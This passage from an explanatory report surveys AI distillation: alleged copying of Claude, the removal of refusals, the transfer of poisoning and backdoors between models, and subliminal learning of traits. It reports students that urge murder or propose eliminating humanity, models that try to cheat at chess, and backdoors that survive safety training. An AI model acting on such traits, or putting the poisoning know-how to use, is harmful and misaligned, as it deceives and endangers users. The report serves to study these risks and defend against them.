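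The number of queries doesn't show how much a developer gained from copying. If gains were proportional to queries, the February figures would mean that MiniMax gained almost 90 times as much from Claude as DeepSeek did. The number does help show how the data could have been used. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would contain about 151 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 20 trillion on which NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra. They would still make up a far larger dataset than is ordinarily used for fine-tuning, such as the 1.3 million conversations that NVIDIA generated with GLM-5. So if the exchanges mattered, they probably did so late in training, when a model learns to reason through problems and use tools.

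A direct estimate would require training the same model with and without the American outputs. The accused companies are best placed to do this but have little reason to publish the result.

### Whether copies are less safe

Distillation can copy some of a model's safeguards but not others. Refusal training changes the model itself, so a student can learn to refuse if its training examples include refusals. A company that mainly collects code and mathematics will collect few refusals. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs are usually separate software, and account checks are part of running a service, so a student can't acquire either by training on the model's outputs. The student's developer may or may not add its own safeguards.

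Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". Neither account includes test results for the accused companies' models. Anthropic's own safeguards plausibly don't transfer, but that doesn't establish how the distilled models respond to harmful requests.

The White House warned in an April memo that distillation can also remove guardrails intended to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics, which would replace one set of restrictions with another.

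An OpenAI study provides firmer evidence about open-weight models in general. Before gpt-oss was released in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the model as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general ability about the same. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

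Although refusals were easy to remove, the altered models scored below o3 across OpenAI's own tests. o3 is a closed model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. On a set of outside biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. It remained worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even after training on additional data for that task, some of which o3 had helped to generate. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models.

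OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it did not give the competing models the same hostile training, so they could be more dangerous at worst than the comparison suggests. The study is also more than a year old, and both open and closed models have improved greatly since. Its result about refusals matters more for distillation. If anyone with the weights and some skill can remove refusals, it makes little difference to a determined attacker whether a student model inherited them. The risk from an open-weight copy depends mainly on what it can do. Inherited refusals still matter for people who use the model as released, and some of the other open-weight models in OpenAI's comparison did refuse harmful biology questions.

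Developers can instead try to limit the ability itself, but OpenAI's attempt in biology had little visible effect. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological material in gpt-oss's pretraining data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in this way. General scientific skill may make up for much of what developers remove, which would fit Anthropic's claim that models can develop dangerous abilities without dangerous examples.

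None of this isolates the effect of distillation. If a distilled model refuses less often than Claude, the cause could be the distillation or that its developer spent less on safety training. Separating the two would require comparing distilled and independently trained models of similar ability that were given the same later safety training.

### Ability gained and misuse observed

Most of the evidence so far concerns what models can do. Evidence of actual misuse is growing, but most of it doesn't involve copied models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found more evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, drawing on security analyses by AI companies. Anthropic's September report describes a suspected Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, as well as extortion gangs that stole data from companies and their customers. These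 attackers used Claude itself, with its safeguards in place.

The absence of documented cases could mean that malicious actors have little need for copies. It could also mean that Anthropic can't see the cases that exist. Anthropic can examine requests to its own service, but someone who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no record with any AI company. The absence is therefore weak evidence that copies are harmless.

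One case shows how hard it can be to separate copying from misuse. Anthropic believes that a user linked to China's military asked Kimi, a Chinese model, to analyse surveillance footage of a single person and judge whether he was behaving abnormally. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had forwarded the request to Claude, an American model.

The clearest harm in Anthropic's account is to privacy. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent their own customers' conversations to Claude, some of which contained names, company data and working passwords. Anthropic found no sign that Moonshot's or DeepSeek's customers knew. This harm came from how the companies gathered their data, so it would have occurred even if the resulting models had been safe.

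For now, a malicious actor can choose between a leading model, which may refuse their requests and whose provider may report or ban them, and a less capable open-weight model that they can use without oversight. Distillation makes misuse easier to the extent that it narrows the difference in capability between the two.

### Defences and their cost to ordinary users

The US agencies recommend detecting suspicious activity, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. Export controls currently help little because they do not cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026).

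Detection works best on patterns, such as tens of thousands of near-identical requests across hundreds of accounts, because a single request for a careful data analysis looks innocent. Anthropic uses software that looks for such patterns, and the company can require customers it suspects to prove their identity. It also says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, because of its stronger safeguards. Zhipu then turned to models whose safeguards it considered weaker, so one company's success in preventing copying can move the problem to another company.

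*RAPID* (2026), a paper on image-generating services, describes detection as valuable for monitoring but insufficient as protection, because attackers can adapt to whatever behaviour a detector looks for. Detection can also catch legitimate customers, since a new business that starts with heavy, repetitive use may look much like a distiller. Anthropic publishes no figures on how often it blocks such customers by mistake.

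Sharing information among companies helps because a campaign that looks small to each one can be large overall. Chen and Zhang cite a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun working together against distillation. But more information about customers' accounts may then pass to companies they have no contract with.

Altered outputs have received the most careful testing. Jiang compared nine versions of this defence using two measures, one for protection and one for the cost to legitimate users:

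$$E = \frac{\text{student's score with the defence}}{\text{student's score without it}} \qquad C = 1 - \frac{\text{teacher's score with the defence}}{\text{teacher's score without it}}$$

A good defence would make both *E* and *C* small. Rewording the teacher's responses as freely as possible gave an *E* of 1.02 in mathematics, meaning that the student did slightly better than before, while the teacher's programming score fell by about 12%. Replacing 30% of the responses with wrong answers lowered the teacher's mathematics score by almost a quarter and barely affected the student's. Removing the reasoning was the only defence that gave substantial protection, with an *E* of 0.46 in mathematics, but it reduced the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, a *C* of 0.84.

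That loss of accuracy may be unusually large. A commercial service can let its model reason in private and show users only the answer and a summary of the reasoning, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The answer should remain as accurate, although users can't check the full reasoning. Jiang also tested only one teacher and one student, both from the Qwen family, and a distiller who made no attempt to get around the defence. One who tried would probably have done better.

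Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They had a model rewrite the teacher's reasoning to make it less useful for training, and found that this strongly hindered students without making the teacher's answers worse. The rewriting could also leave a hidden mark in the student, which would help a company prove copying. However, the company can get this proof only after the student exists. If the student's weights are public by then, the proof can support a lawsuit but can't undo the release.

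Results like these depend on what the tester assumes about the distiller. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) took a defence that had looked effective and found that modest changes to those assumptions could reverse that conclusion. They point out that most published tests, including Ma and colleagues', assume the distiller does not try to adapt. They also warn that regulators and companies may rely on a defence that works only under such conditions, which could leave them worse off than if they had no defence.

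The agencies' proposal to alter responses only for suspected distillers would spare most customers, but it would make mistakes harder to notice. A wrongly suspected researcher or small company would receive worse answers without knowing it, and might then train a model on them.

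## Does deliberately planted material spread from one model to the next?

Planted material can spread between models, but under ordinary conditions it often doesn't. Poisoning normally harms the model that trains on the poisoned data. If developers use that model as a teacher, its answers may pass the planted behaviour to every student model trained on them. The students' developers may never have seen the original data, and it would not appear in their provenance records. A single poisoned open-weight model could affect many developers' students if it is widely used as a teacher.

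Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how serious this is, mostly because they differ in how often the student's developer happens to prompt the teacher about the attacker's chosen subject.

### An experiment in which the bias spread

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who recruits a few of the contractors who write fine-tuning examples. The attacker can slip examples into the teacher model's training data once and controls nothing else. In the main test, the attacker wanted the model to recommend a fictitious shop, Gibble, whenever it summarised a product review.

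The researchers fine-tuned the teacher, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples, of which 25 (0.25%) were poisoned. The teacher then answered 5,000 prompts, 500 from each of ten tasks, including review summaries, and a student with 2 billion parameters trained on the answers. The teacher promoted Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither model promoted it on other tasks, and both scored about as well on general knowledge questions as unpoisoned versions, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

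The rise from 69.4% to 76.9% is no larger than the variation between runs. But the student was also more biased than its teacher when the researchers used other model families or planted other behaviours, including phishing links and insecure code. One such behaviour, suggesting meat dishes in recipe summaries, rose from 46.8% in the teacher to 72.4% in the student.

In a second version, the attacker used 50 poisoned examples and tried to spread the advertising to as many tasks as possible. On tasks that neither model had trained on, students showed the bias 6.0 to 29.2 times as often as their teachers. The smallest multiple was a rise from 5.6% to 33.4%, and the largest was a rise from 1.6% to 46.8%. These multiples are large partly because the teachers' rates were so low. A developer who checked the teacher with the 1.6% rate only on these tasks would have had little warning that its student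 would advertise in almost half its answers to them.

Chaudhari and colleagues helped the attacker considerably by assuming that the poisoned prompts could come from the same tasks that the student's developer would later use, though not the same individual prompts.

### Why ordinary poison rarely gets that far

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, got nearly the opposite result with established poisoning methods: the planted material rarely passed into synthetic data. They fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on data that was 2% poisoned. Many of these models showed the planted behaviour in more than 95% of the tests designed to bring it out. The researchers then gave the models ordinary prompts, as a developer generating synthetic data would. Planted content appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the answers in their main comparison, and the highest rate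 in their detailed results was 1.1%.

Their explanation is that the attacker does not control what people ask the teacher. One attack, meant to make a model praise Donald Trump, affects synthetic data only if someone asks about him. Liang and colleagues examined over 4.3 million prompts from public training datasets and found that at most 0.24% of any dataset concerned the targeted subject. Adding more poison to the teacher's data would not change what people ask.

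Liang and colleagues then showed that an attacker who designs poison to spread can get far more of it into synthetic data. The resistance they first observed therefore comes from a weakness in existing attacks, and developers can't count on it against new ones.

### The arithmetic of spread

A simple calculation reconciles the two studies. If the teacher is biased only on the targeted topic, the expected number of tainted examples in the student's data is

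$$T = N \times s \times b$$

where *N* is the number of examples, *s* is the share of prompts on the topic, and *b* is the teacher's rate of biased answers on that topic.

Suppose a developer generates 100,000 examples with a teacher whose bias rate is 69.4%. If 1% of the prompts concern the topic, the teacher answers 1,000 of them and produces about 694 tainted examples. If the share is 0.001%, it answers one relevant prompt, and the expected number of tainted examples is less than one. The table applies the same bias rate to four cases. Liang and colleagues measured the 0.09% share in the third row in a real dataset.

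| Case | Examples | Share of prompts on the topic | Tainted examples | Tainted share of the student's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhari and colleagues' targeted test | 5,000 | 10% | 347 | 6.9% |
| Common topic | 100,000 | 1% | 694 | 0.7% |
| Rare topic | 100,000 | 0.09% | 62 | 0.06% |
| Very rare topic | 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.7 | 0.0007% |

The first row also suggests why the students became more biased than their teachers. The teacher trained on 25 biased examples, which made up 0.25% of its data, while the distilled data used to train the student contained roughly 347, or 6.9%.

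The third row is more worrying if the number of tainted examples matters rather than their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that the number matters. In its experiments, about 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If something similar holds for synthetic data, large datasets are dangerous even when the topic is rare. At a topic share of 0.09%, a dataset of about 400,000 examples would contain 250 tainted ones. That is less than a third the size of NVIDIA's set of chat conversations.

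*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for a different attack, in which a teacher model's answers to general prompts carry a hidden bias in favor of a person, country or religion. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. If the share of poisoned examples determines the effect, generating more data on the same mix of topics makes no difference. Nobody seems to have established which rule applies to a bias like the Gibble advertising.

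### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Some poisoned models have a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called a trigger. Ordinary prompts almost never contain a rare trigger, so the arithmetic implies that such a backdoor should seldom reach a student model.

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this with teachers from three model families, each with a backdoor that made it refuse any request containing a certain rare string. Each student trained on its teacher's responses to 3,000 prompts. When none of the prompts contained the string, the backdoor did not transfer in any family. In one family, it transferred with 150 prompts containing the string but not with 60. An attacker would therefore need some influence over the student's prompts as well as over the teacher. That is possible if, for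 example, a developer downloads a model and a set of prompts from the same publisher.

The researchers also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher. In one arrangement, students from two of the three model families learned the backdoor almost as well from the 150 poisoned examples alone. A developer who vets the teacher but not the prompts and responses gathered elsewhere can therefore still end up with a backdoored student.

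Whether a planted behaviour spreads also depends on the form of distillation. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained some students on a teacher's text and others on its probabilities. The students trained on text picked up almost none of a refusal backdoor. When students learned from the probabilities on ordinary instructions, they refused between 19% and 85.5% of triggered prompts, depending on the student, even though none had seen an example of the backdoor. The probabilities show a slight shift towards refusing that may never change the words a teacher produces. The 85.5% came from a trigger designed to survive distillation, so it doesn't contradict the result from Sumit and colleagues, who used a plain rare string.

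On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts, appears to be even riskier. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put the trigger in 2% of the training prompts. Students distilled on-policy showed the planted behaviour on 89.2% of triggered prompts, compared with 56.7% for students trained on the teacher's text. Discarding the students' harmful attempts before the teacher scored them did not stop the spread, so the teacher's probabilities must have carried it. The risk is therefore greater when the teacher is an open-weight model or a company's own, since customers of closed models rarely see the probabilities.

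### What filtering and later training remove

Chaudhari and colleagues tried three kinds of filter on the poisoned examples, and all failed. The first used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, on the theory that tampered text will look odd. The poisoned answers averaged 7.8 and ordinary ones 14.1, so the poison looked more natural than the clean data. The second, software that detects toxic or hostile language, missed the poisoned examples because a polite shop recommendation contains no such language. The third, a general-purpose model that rated examples for bias, gave the poisoned ones the same low scores as clean ones, since nothing in particular marked a shop's name as suspicious.

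Draganov and colleagues found that some planted traits survive even filters built by people who know exactly what the attack is. They recommend auditing the trained model and examining its internal workings in addition to filtering.

Rewording can also remove some poison, which matters because a clean teacher may reword a web page that somebody else has tampered with. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that material posted in public comment sections could reach about 0.13% of the documents in a typical web-based training set. They found that synthetic rewriting eliminated unnatural strings but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, as expected, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, including any false statements.

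Graf and colleagues found that later training on clean data partly removes a planted preference. They planted a preference for one company over a rival during pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 709 million.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) is less encouraging. Researchers pretrained three models on data that was at most 0.1% poisoned, then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived, and the larger models were more susceptible, according to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. In the largest, with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of triggered prompts. A prompt counted as a success if any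 of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command, so the rate for a single attempt could be as low as about 8%. Even at that rate, an agent that runs many tasks a day would soon produce the command if the trigger kept appearing.

The two results may differ because they involve different kinds of behaviour. Clean conversations can weaken a general preference, but they rarely contain the trigger for a backdoor, so the model has little chance to unlearn the backdoor. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

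### Adversarial training as a remedy

Thakur and Hausenloy propose adversarial training, but no published study appears to have tested it against a poisoned teacher. It would work only if developers could bring out the planted behaviour, recognise it as a fault and then train the model to stop.

For a bias without a trigger, this seems feasible. A developer who asked Chaudhari and colleagues' teacher for 500 review summaries would get around 347 that mention Gibble, and could train the student on corrected versions. But the developer may not realize that the mentions are a fault. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest writing rules for each task, such as a ban on recommending alternative products in a review summary. A model would check every example against the rules, and a person would review the ones it flags. They did not test the idea, and somebody would still have to think of the right rule.

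Backdoors are much harder to train away. A rare trigger is unlikely to pass to a student, but its rarity also makes it hard for the developer to find, because 100,000 synthetic attacks written without knowledge of the trigger may not include it once. Sumit and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hid the behaviour better.

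Fu and colleagues propose a defence aimed at the distillation process. They found that the backdoor depended on how the teacher's probabilities for the same prompt differed with and without the trigger. Removing those differences nearly eliminated the planted behaviour in the students. But they knew which prompts contained the trigger, which a developer using an unfamiliar teacher would not know.

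Synthetic adversarial training also carries a risk, because the model being trained learns from the model that writes the attacks. Thakur and Hausenloy warn that models trained on such data may go on to generate more of it, and they call for careful oversight of this loop. If the first generator is poisoned, a developer could spread the poison while trying to remove it.

### Cases outside experiments

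There appears to be no public record of planted material passing from a teacher to a student outside an experiment. Poisoning of individual models and datasets is better documented. The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) lists four prominent cases:

- Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016;
- attacks on Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION in 2023;
- the Pravda network, which it classes as state-level poisoning of AI and Wikipedia;
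- a 2018 study of models that predict doses of the drug warfarin.

The last of these was itself research, and none is a case of one model infecting another.

People are trying to poison models. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a covert trade in China that inserts false data and backdoors into large models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who want to corrupt training data. Security teams have started to plan for attacks through shared components. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model copies could make coding agents run an attacker's commands.

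The lack of documented spread is only mildly reassuring, because a student model with a planted bias can pass the usual benchmarks, and a company that discovered the bias would have little incentive to announce it. The closest thing to a real case is the political slant NVIDIA found in some of its teacher models' answers. It is not publicly known whether anyone planted the slant, or whether any of it got past the company's filters into the finished model.

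## Can traits pass through data that looks harmless?

In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to the trait, such as lists of numbers. In the poisoning experiments, by contrast, the fictitious shop was visible in the student's training data, although filters missed it. Several research groups have reproduced subliminal learning. The effect is strongest when the teacher and student come from the same base model, and it depends heavily on how the developer trains the student.

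### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated the effect in five steps:

1. They gave a teacher a trait. In the best-known version, the teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, with a system prompt (an instruction that precedes every request) telling it that it loved owls.
2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers.
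3. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining answers, without the owl prompt.
5. They asked this student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The student chose owls more than 60% of the time. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite chose them 12% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version published in Nature in April 2026. Training on numbers therefore does not in itself make a model favour owls. The researchers found similar shifts for other animals and for trees.

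The researchers then trained students on numbers from misaligned teachers, meaning models that tend to give harmful answers their developers would not want. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the students still gave harmful answers. One student told a user who had had enough of their husband to murder him in his sleep, a reply that Live Science used for the title of its article, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a student proposed eliminating humanity.

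The effect also appeared with more useful kinds of data, such as computer code, which passed on a preference for owls. In another test, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and contained nothing misaligned. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. This test is the closest to ordinary practice, because developers often train models on a teacher's reasoning and filter it in much the same way.

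Cloud and colleagues also tried to find the traits in the data. They asked language models to classify the examples, gave a model many examples at once to see whether it would pick up the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably detected the traits.

### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same parameters and the teacher then changes slightly. If the student takes one small enough training step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step cannot move the student away from the teacher.

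The argument is short when training minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and let the teacher's parameters be θ₀ + ε*d*, where *d* is the direction of the teacher's change and ε is a small number. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about ε*Jd*. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of each adjustment, the student's step is

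$$\Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\,J^\top J d$$

The inner product of this step with *d* is positive if the student moves in the teacher's direction and negative if it moves the other way:

$$d \cdot \Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative. The result is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for the chosen inputs. The argument holds even if those inputs are unrelated to what the teacher learned.

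Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated a test from the original study using handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial parameters and learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It never trained on a digit or a label, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, against about 10% by chance.

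The theorem covers only the first step from the shared starting point. After that, a step could in principle lead the student away from the teacher. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured every step of the digit experiment. About 78% of steps pointed slightly towards the trait, with an average cosine of only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. These small pushes added up over many steps. When they removed the push towards the trait from each step, accuracy fell to chance, although the student copied the spare outputs as well as before.

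The theorem also assumes that the teacher has changed only slightly from the starting point it shares with the student. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested conventional networks alongside quantum ones and found that transfer first rises as the teacher learns more, then falls once the teacher has moved too far from that starting point. The theorem also doesn't predict how large the effect will be. In the paper's tests on conventional networks, students that copied the teacher's ordinary digit outputs instead of its spare ones picked up between almost none and about 40% of a hidden fault in how the teacher classified clothing.

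For models with different starting parameters, the theorem offers no guarantee, but it doesn't rule out transfer either.

### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

Developers rarely train chatbots on lists of random numbers, but they do train them on huge amounts of reworded text, as Arcee AI did for Trinity Large. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tests whether rewording can pass on a trait when the meaning stays the same.

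Researchers told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and then had it write many paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. A second model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less or contained words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. The model trained on the dolphin lover's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than models trained on paraphrases from a model with no stated preference. For eagles, the increase was 11.1 points. The effects for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

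The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that attacked dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Hostile sentences about eagles produced a rise of 12.8 points for eagles. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences had no significant effect, so frequent mention of dolphins can't explain the result. A further check found softened or reversed meanings in only 0.3% of the dolphin paraphrases, so softened insults probably don't explain it either.

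No person systematically checked the paraphrases, and the strong results are limited to two animals and one small model. The study also used fine-tuning, with the same base model for teacher and student, so it doesn't show that traits pass on when a developer pretrains a new model on another company's paraphrases.

### The case that it is an artefact of training

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), argued that the effect is a fragile by-product of one training method. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. The developer freezes the model's original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix *W*₀, the result is

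$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix with *r* columns, *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows, and α scales the change. The number *r* is the adapter's rank. It limits how many independent directions the change can use. Full fine-tuning of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 has only about 65,500.

Nief and colleagues trained students at ranks from 1 to 512, mostly on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model. Transfer rose with rank and then fell. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, another open-weight model. They couldn't check the original GPT results in the same way because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

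They also found that the student usually showed the teacher's preference only when tested with the same system prompt used in training. One student, whose teacher preferred wolves, was trained with Qwen's standard prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. With that prompt, it named wolves in 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% before training. The figure was 12.9% with no system prompt and 19.9% with a prompt introducing the model as ChatGPT. For cat and eagle preferences, switching off the adapter only where the word "Qwen" appeared removed most of the effect. The new preference apparently depended on words present throughout training.

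If Nief and colleagues were right on every point, developers who use full fine-tuning would have little to worry about, and changing the system prompt would often suppress an unwanted trait.

### More data brings the effect back

In November, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and removed much of that reassurance. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low-rank adapters need larger adjustments than high-rank ones. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each rank, transfer no longer rose and then fell. It was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as the rank increased.

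Full fine-tuning needed more data to pass on a teacher's preference. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 adapter. With 500,000 sequences, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly. Repeating sequences did not make up for having fewer of them, as high-rank students that went through 10,000 sequences 40 times acquired less of the preference than those that went through 25,800 sequences twice.

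Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few examples and much freedom to adjust its weights can memorise the examples. When there are too many to memorise, or when the adapter is too small, it becomes easier for the student to adopt the general tendency behind the numbers, including the preference for cats. Penalties that keep a student's weights close to their starting values also strengthened transfer, although developers might expect them to prevent unwanted side effects.

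Other experiments also suggest that transfer doesn't require LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes transfer without LoRA from teachers that were biased by directly changing their internal activity instead of by prompting them.

There are two reasons to be cautious about Feng and colleagues' results. First, they chose the learning rates that made each trait strongest, while a developer would normally choose the rate that best predicts unseen data. When they applied the developer's rule, preferences for cats and dolphins still passed at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs hardly passed at any rank. Second, they tested students with the same default prompt as in training, so their results don't address the finding about matching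 prompts. That finding offers limited protection in practice, because Nief and colleagues observed some transfer even with an empty system prompt, apparently tied to the formatting marks that surround every message in a chat.

### How numbers could carry a preference

Nief and colleagues describe one account of the mechanism, from Simon Schrodi and colleagues, in which traits pass through a small number of "divergent tokens" in the data. A teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would continue most number lists in the same way, but at a few positions one might write 384 and the other 391. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded these tokens from the student's training, the transfer mostly disappeared.

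This locates the signal but doesn't explain why learning to write 384 should make a model favour owls. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposes that some tokens are entangled because a model must represent a very large vocabulary in a much smaller internal space. Making "owl" more likely then also makes certain unrelated numbers more likely, and vice versa. Entanglement can't be the whole explanation, because Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference still passed to students trained only on tokens that were not entangled.

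Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain this more fully in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The vector changes everything the model writes, including its number lists, and a student that learns to reproduce those lists learns a similar vector. When the researchers cancelled the vector in the teacher but left the prompt in place, students acquired almost none of the preference. This explanation can also be used to predict which traits will pass. For four of the 16 animals, adding the vector to the original model did not make it prefer that animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

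Some of the signal is simply how often certain numbers appear. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's answers, then replaced every number in a set of neutral answers with a random draw that matched those frequencies. The replacements had no connection with the prompt or with each other, but they still carried 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of small models and 5% to 36% in another.

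### How much passes between different base models

Cloud and colleagues found that number lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass a preference to Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary because a student model without one cannot connect odd numbers to the same bias.

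Later experiments found that traits can also pass between different models, but the effects were much weaker. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small student models and counted how many favoured the target animal more than every comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had received their pretraining data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Feng and colleagues trained two students on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent.

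The hidden bias that Draganov and colleagues passed on through answers to general prompts crosses between model families more easily. Feng and colleagues found a likely reason in one of the datasets, which came from a teacher that favoured Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A newer judge model rejected about half of the answers it reviewed that contained such words. When the researchers regenerated the data and filtered it with that judge, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often. So a better filter can catch some of what passes between unrelated models, because some of it is carried by faint traces of meaning in the text.

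In practice, the model that generates training data often shares a base model with the one trained on it. This happens in self-distillation, when a company uses one version of a model to train another version from the same base, and when someone fine-tunes a popular open-weight model on data from another variant of it. NVIDIA trained Nemotron on conversations from GLM-5, which has a different base model, and these experiments suggest a much smaller risk in that case.

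### More serious traits and more realistic training

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits more complex than a favourite animal (skills, backdoors and a tendency to cheat) can pass in the same way. The table gives their main results.

| Trait | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | Same model before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% |
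| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | About 90,000 number lists | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Trying to cheat in a computer chess game | 100,000 number lists | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% |

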